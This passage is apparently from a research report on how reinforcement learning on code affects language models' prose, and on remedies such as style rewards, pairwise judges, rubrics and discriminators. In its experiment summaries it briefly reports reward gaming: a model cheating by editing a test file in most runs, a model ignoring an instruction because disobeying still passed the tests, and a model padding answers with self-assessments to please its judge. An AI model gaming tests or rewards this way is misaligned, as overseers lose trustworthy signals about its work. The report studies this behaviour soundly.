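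AlpacaEval is also an imperfect guide to readable prose. Think scored higher than Instruct at both sizes, even though the 7-billion-parameter Think model showed the strongest signs of dense writing in Clark, Martin and Mahowald's translation test. The judge may have given more weight to accuracy or completeness than to readability.

### DeepSeek's V3 family and closed models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model as its chat model V3. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and R1's was easier, so the base model didn't determine how well the two models wrote.

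In March 2025, DeepSeek released an updated chat model, V3-0324. China Daily (2025) reported that it scored 49.2 on LiveCodeBench, up from V3's 39.2, and that DeepSeek had also improved the model's Chinese writing. DeepSeek said the new model had better style and content, wrote better medium-length and long texts, and was "aligned with the R1 writing style". The company evidently considered the style of R1, a model known for mathematics and code, worth imitating.

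If DeepSeek's claim is right, coding and Chinese prose improved together. But the claim is the company's own, includes no measurement of the writing, and doesn't cover English. Dataquest's *DeepSeek-V3-0324 launched on the AI development platform Hugging Face* reports that the two chat models have exactly the same structure, but that alone doesn't prove they started from the same pretrained parameters. DeepSeek probably did reuse them, because pretraining a model of that size again would have been expensive.

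Outsiders depend on the company to say whether two closed models share a base model, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They can't tell this from version numbers. Opus 4.7 could be a new round of post-training on the base model of Opus 4.6 or have a different base, and the same is true of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the bases differ, changes in pretraining could also explain a change in the prose.

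### An experiment that could isolate the effect of coding

To find out whether coding rewards change prose, researchers could start several RL runs from one SFT checkpoint and vary the amount of coding. The difficulty is that a run with more coding tasks has fewer of everything else if its length is fixed. Worse prose could then be due either to the coding or to the missing practice. Four kinds of run would separate these explanations:

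| Run | RL training |
|---|---|
| Short general | 1,000 steps on general tasks |
| Long general | 2,000 steps on general tasks |
| Code | 1,000 steps on general tasks and 1,000 on code, mixed together |
| Mathematics | 1,000 steps on general tasks and 1,000 on mathematics, mixed together |

If the model from the code run writes worse than the one from the short general run, the extra coding steps made its prose worse. If it writes as well as the short-run model but worse than the one from the long general run, coding only took up steps that could have improved the writing. The mathematics run tests whether any extra training on checkable tasks might have the same effect as code. Researchers could add runs with 25% or 75% coding to see whether the effect grows with the share of coding. They should decide in advance which checkpoint to test, such as the last one, so that selection doesn't influence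 the result.

Comparing two kinds of training run would require several seeds of each. Suppose the share of readers who prefer a model's writing varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With three seeds per kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so even a five-point difference could be luck. With eight seeds per kind, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. With more readers, we could measure each model more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how a different seed would have turned out.

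Readers who don't know which model wrote which text would then compare the models' explanations of the same bug fix. Matching the texts for length and content prevents readers from simply choosing the longer or more accurate answer. Matched pairs can reveal differences in word choice, sentence structure and order, but not in density, because both texts express the same content in the same number of words. To find out whether coding training makes a model leave out background, researchers would also need to test how well readers understand the unmatched answers.

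Published work covers parts of this design. Karouzos and colleagues compared models from one base that had RL on different kinds of task, including code, but those models had no SFT and a language model judged their stories. In its data tests, the Olmo team added coding examples and measured chat, but did so in SFT. The team's experiment with precise instructions is closest to the proposed design because it started from an SFT checkpoint and compared a narrow reward with a broad mixture. However, unlike a unit test, a reward for obeying instructions about wording acts directly on the text.

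An outside group could run the full experiment, because the Allen Institute has published the checkpoints, data and training code for Olmo 3. The institute reports that one pass through the RL data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model takes about seven days on five machines. If each machine has eight processors, a run would cost about $13,000 at the institute's price of $2 per processor-hour. Eight seeds of each of the four kinds would cost about $430,000, before paying any readers, though shorter runs would be cheaper.

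## Ways to keep writing good while training on code

Developers can try to protect a model's writing before the cause of the harm is known. They can reward clear writing as well as working code, train the model to write more like people, or change how the parts of training fit together. They can also leave the model unchanged and give it better instructions. Most of the relevant experiments used stories or essays rather than explanations of code, and in several of them the remedy gave the model new bad habits.

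### How much a style reward should count

The simplest remedy adds a second score to the reward:

R = R_code + w·R_style

Here R_code is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, R_style is a judge's score between 0 and 1, and w is the weight the developers choose. Suppose the model makes three attempts at the leap-year bug:

| Attempt | R_code | R_style | R if w = 0 | R if w = 0.5 | R if w = 1 | R if w = 2 |
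|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, dense message | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Passes, plain message | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fails, very clear message | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

With no style reward, the two working patches tie. With a style weight of 2, the failed patch scores higher than the working patch with the dense message, so if the group contained only those two, training would teach the model to explain broken code well. A weight below 1 prevents this because the style reward can then never make up for failing the tests.

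A low weight also has a drawback. GRPO reinforces every attempt that scores above the group's average. With a weight of 0.5, the average is 0.97, so GRPO still reinforces the dense message, which scores 1.1. With a weight of 1, the average is 1.27 and only the plain message scores above it. But no fixed weight is right for every group. If this group had contained a second failure like the first, the average with a weight of 1 would have been 1.18, and training would have reinforced the dense message again.

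*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed weight with a penalty that varies by group. One model scored the quality of each answer's writing, and another checked whether the answer obeyed the rules in the prompt, such as a word limit. Every answer that broke a rule then lost enough points to fall below the group's average. Suppose three answers score 8, 7 and 4, and the first breaks a rule. Subtracting 4 points from it lowers its score to 4 and the average to 5, so only the answer with 7 is above average.

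The researchers compared this method with simpler rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. Language models graded both writing tests. The second column shows how often the model's answer beat a reference answer chosen by experts.

| Reward | WritingBench | Wins on WriteEval | Following complex instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% |
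| Rule checks only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% |
| Both, with equal fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% |
| Both, with the changing penalty | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% |

The model trained only on rule checks is the most relevant to coding, because those checks, like unit tests, don't measure how well an answer reads. Its wins fell from about 35 to 11 out of 890. This is fairly direct evidence that RL can make writing worse when nothing rewards good writing. But the rules were about the text itself, and having to include a required phrase can make a letter stilted in a way that fixing a bug doesn't.

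The changing penalty did better than fixed weights on every test in the table, though much of its lead may come from a separate step that discarded uninformative groups. Without that step, the model scored 7.34 on WritingBench. When people compared 200 pairs of answers, they preferred the full method to fixed weights in 33.5% of pairs. In the rest, they preferred fixed weights or called a tie.

Developers could penalize a failed test the way they penalize a broken rule, but that penalty guarantees only that a failed patch scores below average, and it could still score above a working one. In the leap-year example, subtracting 0.6 from the failed patch's score would leave it at 0.3, higher than the 0.2 for the working patch with the dense message. Training would then discourage the working patch more than the broken one.

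### Judges that compare two answers

A good weight doesn't help much if the judge's scores are bad. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of judge, mainly on Chinese writing. One was an ordinary reward model, which scores one answer at a time. The other reads two answers, writes criteria that suit the request, criticises both and scores each from 0 to 10.

To use the second judge in RL, the trainer picks a random answer from each group and compares the group's answers with it. Answers that win get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. If one result is much more common than the other, the trainer discards the group, since the comparison answer was probably unusually good or bad.

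The researchers trained Qwen3-32B-Base with each judge. With the ordinary reward model, some answers turned into gibberish early in training. The model also learnt to add passages explaining how well it had met the request. These passages made up 22% of its average answer, compared with less than 5% with the pairwise judge. On the company's own writing test, the version trained with the pairwise judge scored 3.84 and the other scored 2.83.

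The version that produced gibberish also scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest of any model in the study, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen it.

The pairwise judge was worse than the ordinary reward model at predicting which of two answers people had preferred. It was right 57.5% and 54.8% of the time on two sets of writing, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the reward model. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how it will work in training, where the model keeps producing new answers that may exploit the judge's mistakes. The two runs also used different RL algorithms, so the judge may not be the only reason for the better result.

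The benefit was less clear when training began from a model that had already been through SFT. People compared the resulting models on 166 requests. They preferred the pairwise version 28 times and the other version 18 times, with 120 ties, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even specialised judges are often wrong. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a judge partly on the preferences of professional screenwriters, and it agreed with human judgements 68% of the time. If its errors were random, the average push towards better stories would be 36% as strong as with a perfect judge (0.68 − 0.32), and longer training could make up for that. Consistent errors are worse because longer training reinforces them. If the judge overrates lyrical endings, for example, longer training will produce more of them.

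### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric splits a judgement into criteria, such as "defines its terms" or "puts the main result first", and a judge model scores the writing on each one. Rubrics let developers specify what they want, but a model can learn to satisfy the criteria without writing better. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a model to write stories. The model's reward rose steadily, but comparisons by a separate judge showed no consistent improvement over the original model's stories.

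Their remedy was to compare stories in pairs and introduce the criteria one at a time. A frozen copy of the original model judged the pairs. Every 100 steps, the trainer added a criterion and gave it half the total weight, and the older criteria shared the rest. The resulting version of Qwen3-4B beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons on a fiction benchmark, while a version trained with a fixed rubric won 57.5%. People preferred its writing to the original's 70.5% of the time.

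Using a copy of the model as the judge is easy, but it could be a poor way to fix dense explanations, because the copy can decode a label such as "B2" as easily as the model can.

*Aligning Autoresearch* gives a reason to distrust ready-made judges as well. The researchers removed one section from each of a set of well-written computer science papers, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length, and used the same two models as judges. When a judge simply chose the better version, it chose the AI's 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged. When it used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped design, the AI's version scored higher every time.

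Part of the problem was that the rubrics were checklists, because the prompt that generated them asked for the concrete claims, methods and results that the section had to convey. An AI could score well by summarizing the whole paper in its introduction, while the human writer lost points for leaving details to later sections. Both versions were about the same length, so covering more points made the writing denser. This supports the idea that checklist grading can make prose dense, although the evidence comes from sections of papers, not reports on coding work.

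The researchers assumed that the published sections were better than the AI's. They did not report asking readers to compare the two, and they chose the papers using another AI model's ratings of writing quality. The result is good evidence that these judges disagree with expert writers about what to leave out, but weaker evidence that readers would agree with the experts.

To correct the judges, the researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite the prompt that generated the rubrics, and kept the version that most favoured the human sections. On papers held back for checking, the average gap went from 4.2 points in favour of the AI sections to 2.8 points in favour of the human ones. The new rubrics rewarded sections for leaving out material that belonged elsewhere.

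They then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B with RL. Its score for paper sections rose from 8.1 to 9.6, on a scale where the human sections get 10. In a small blind test on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's in 16 of 18 comparisons. The same method helped much less with Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers think the judge they used in training was part of the reason. These tests covered only writing, so they don't show whether the model could still code as well as before.

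### Training a model to write like people

Another approach is to show the model good human work and reward it for producing something similar. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, did this with a method called VARL. Alongside the model they were training, they trained a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell human answers from the first model's. The reward is

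R = R_code × D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. As the model improves, the discriminator keeps learning from its latest answers. If the model starts to overuse a phrase, the discriminator can use the phrase to recognise its work, and the reward for it falls.

The researchers tested the method on bug fixing, with 22,000 training examples from programming competitions. Human programmers usually fix a bug by changing a few lines, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when trained only to pass the tests, learnt to rewrite whole programs. Training with VARL raised its accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same level as training only to pass the tests, and its edits were close in size to human ones. SFT on the human fixes produced small edits but did little to improve accuracy.

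Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the problem of keeping prose good while training on code, because it improved both correctness and style in one run. But it improved the style of the code. The discriminator received only the problem, the buggy program and the fixed program, so the reward didn't depend on how the model explained its fix.

Multiplying the scores gives every failed patch zero and leaves no weight to choose. Damani and colleagues say this makes correctness the main objective, which is true when comparing individual answers but less true of a model's general way of working. They show that the expected reward equals the pass rate multiplied by a measure of how human the answers look. Suppose one way of working passes 90% of the time with an average D of 0.3, and another passes 50% of the time with an average D of 0.8. The expected rewards are 0.27 and 0.40, so training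 would favour the one that fails more often. Adding the scores, with a weight of 0.5 on D, would favour the more reliable one, by 1.05 to 0.90.

Adding and multiplying worked about equally well for bug fixing. Multiplying was much better on a set of arithmetic puzzles where the model could cheat by editing the test file. The model cheated about 1% of the time with VARL, compared with more than 96% of the time with SFT followed by test-only RL, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

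The discriminator can also learn to rely on the wrong features. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. The researchers fixed this by giving the discriminator a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. A description might leave out details that make an explanation hard to follow, such as an undefined label, so developers would have to choose carefully what the discriminator sees.

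AI developers would also have to choose the examples of human writing carefully, because programmers often write short, cryptic notes for colleagues who already know the project. A model that learnt to imitate those notes would sound human but still confuse the customer who reported the bug. Explanations written for people who had not followed the work would be better examples.

### Rewarding features that a program can count

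A program can measure some features of style exactly, which is cheaper than using a judge and leaves less room for error. *Aligning Autoresearch* used 12 such features when training a model to continue stories, including sentence length, paragraph count and punctuation. For each feature f, the program computes

z_f = |x_f − h_f| / σ_f

where x_f is the value in the model's text, h_f is the value in the human continuation of the same story, and σ_f is the standard deviation among human texts. The feature gets full marks if z is 1 or less, and the mark then falls steadily until z reaches 4. The trainer multiplies the judge's score by the average of the 12 marks.

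| Average per story continuation | Human | Original model | RL with judge only | RL with judge and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Judge's score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

With the judge alone, sentences became much longer than those humans wrote. The program corrected most of the extra length without lowering the judge's score.

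Because the marks are averaged, a model that ignores one feature loses at most a twelfth of the reward. It could give up on human-like sentence length if this raised the judge's score from 8.2 to 9.0. Counting also catches only the features somebody thought to include, and a model can swap one habit for another, as Opus 5 did with its double hyphens. For coding reports, a more useful program might count names and abbreviations in the closing message that were neither in the user's request nor explained earlier in the message.

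### Why a style reward can create new mannerisms

People who rate answers have habits of their own. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues argue that raters tend to favour familiar text, even when it is no better. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what this could do. Suppose a rater's score is the true quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α·log π_ref(y). The best policy is then proportional to

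π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

If two openings for an email are equally good and the reference model uses the first 90% of the time, the odds in favour of the first are 9 to 1. If α equals β, training squares these odds to 81 to 1, and the model uses the first opening about 99% of the time. A weaker KL penalty makes this worse, because a smaller β raises the odds to a higher power.

Such a bias would favour clichés more than density. Developers who use human preferences to correct dense technical prose might therefore make it smoother but full of stock phrases. That could be an improvement for someone who needs to understand a bug fix, but heavy users would soon notice the phrases.

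Models also learn the preferences of AI judges. When Damani and colleagues trained a story-writing model only to score well with an AI judge, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other models' stories. Yet the model won more comparisons with human stories, even when a different, stronger judge compared them. So a second judge may share the first one's preferences.

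Training on a single set of rubrics can have the same effect. After its first round of RL, the model in *Aligning Autoresearch* scored 11.0 on the rubrics it trained on, better than the human writers' 10. On a second set, which the researchers designed to catch its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, down from the original model's 10.4. Training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4.

Sometimes it is better to remove a reward than to add one, as OpenAI did when it found that its Nerdy reward favoured mentions of goblins. If a length penalty or a checklist is making the prose dense, a new reward for clarity would have to counteract it throughout training. Exempting the model's closing message from the length penalty would be simpler.

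### Changing how the parts of training fit together

If developers train a model on conversation first and code afterwards, the model may go a long time without being rewarded for explaining things to people. They can avoid this by mixing the tasks in a single stage. DeepSeek did this for V3.2, combining training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences.

Mixing in chat prompts helped in the smaller experiments by Bhaskar's team and the Olmo team, but it rewards good writing only on prompts where the writing is scored. If only tests score the coding sessions, the messages the model writes at the end of those sessions can still get worse. The model might write pleasant emails and still produce dense reports. To prevent this, developers would have to score the writing in the closing messages too.

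A second arrangement is to train specialists, such as one model for code and one for writing, and then combine them by on-policy distillation. The developers of two other open models, GLM-5 and MiMo-V2-Flash, used distillation of this kind. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer of its own. A specialist, the teacher, reads the answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then moves the student towards the teacher, using for each token

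log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student model begins a closing message with "B2", to which it gave a probability of 0.2 and a writing teacher gives 0.01. The natural log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is −3.0, so training makes the student less likely to start that way. If the teacher gives the next word a higher probability than the student did, that word becomes more likely. A unit test gives one score to a whole session, whereas the teacher scores each word, so training can discourage a single word without discouraging the patch.

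The outcome depends on which teacher is used for each part of a coding session. If the coding specialist teaches the whole session, the student will learn its closing messages as well as its patches, including any dense writing. Developers could use the writing specialist for the closing message instead, provided it can follow a long coding session well enough to identify what needs explaining.

Neither arrangement guarantees good prose, and a model could have a high average across benchmarks and still write badly. The useful test for a distilled model is to compare its explanations of finished coding tasks with the writing specialist's and the coding specialist's explanations of the same tasks.

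Developers can also change the coding tasks so that they involve a user. *Aligning Autoresearch* turned programming problems into conversations in which a simulated user gradually revealed what was needed, while tests still provided the reward. Training on these conversations raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on a benchmark of repairs to real software from 34.9% to 38.5%, while training on the original problems lowered it to 27.1%. However, the conversations also raised a measure of how often the user had to correct the model, from 2.91 to 3.44. The training made the model better at finding out what people wanted, but didn't reward it for being easy to understand.

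### Repair by instruction

The easiest remedy is to put writing instructions in the prompt. They take effect at once, leave the model's parameters unchanged, and are easy to remove. They can also describe a particular reader, whom training can't anticipate. The same bug fix may need a one-sentence explanation for the engineer who maintains the code and a paragraph for the customer who complained. OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest such instructions for long tasks.

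The bug-fixing experiment shows how training can undermine an instruction. Damani and colleagues told every model to correct the code and not rewrite it from scratch. The model trained only on test results learnt to rewrite it anyway, because rewriting passed the tests and obeying the instruction added nothing to the reward. Telling a model to write plainly may fail in the same way if its coding tasks included such instructions but the reward didn't depend on following them.

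Instructions can also distract a model from its work. *Aligning Autoresearch* gave its models a target length because sections written without one could be two or three times as long as the originals. Strong models met the target but tended to use a lot of their reasoning on it, for instance by counting words. Repeating the instructions just before the answer also reduced the number of correct solutions from Qwen3-32B.

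Training is a better remedy than a prompt instruction when nearly every user wants the same thing, such as having terms defined, because most people will never write that instruction. A company can put it in the system prompt for its own products, but developers who build on the model may leave it out. It is still worth trying the instruction first. If it produces clear explanations, the model can still write them, and the company can train the model on those explanations with the instruction removed.

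### What to check at each checkpoint

Coding scores won't reveal a decline in prose, and the score from a writing reward may go up while the writing gets worse. Developers need some measurements that training doesn't use:

| What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Readers' answers to questions about a coding report, when they haven't seen the session | They make more mistakes than with the previous model's reports |
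| Blind comparisons with the current public model | Readers prefer the current model's explanations |
| Scores from a judge that played no part in training | They stall or fall while the training judge's scores rise |
| Length, sentence length, punctuation and undefined names | They move steadily away from good human examples |
| Variety among answers to the same prompt | Answers become more alike without becoming more correct |
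| The same request in a plain chat, in the coding tool and after a long session | The writing gets worse in only one of these settings |

Jia and colleagues used a separate judge in this way, trained on preferences for their own test requests. It gave low scores to the model whose gibberish had scored well on WritingBench. To measure variety, Motwani and colleagues tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. On one writing benchmark, their method kept 93% of the original model's entropy, while training with a fixed rubric kept 73%.

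Programs and judge models are cheap enough to run on every checkpoint. Human readers cost more, so a company might use them only on the few checkpoints it is considering for release and whenever a cheaper measure changes sharply. With 400 blind comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a 52% to 48% result could easily be due to chance. The checks should continue until training ends because some changes come late. For example, the word "wait" spread late in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

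If explanations get worse, developers can audit the saved rollouts, as OpenAI did for goblins, to find which part of the reward favoured the dense messages. They can then change that part and repeat the run from the last checkpoint that wrote well.
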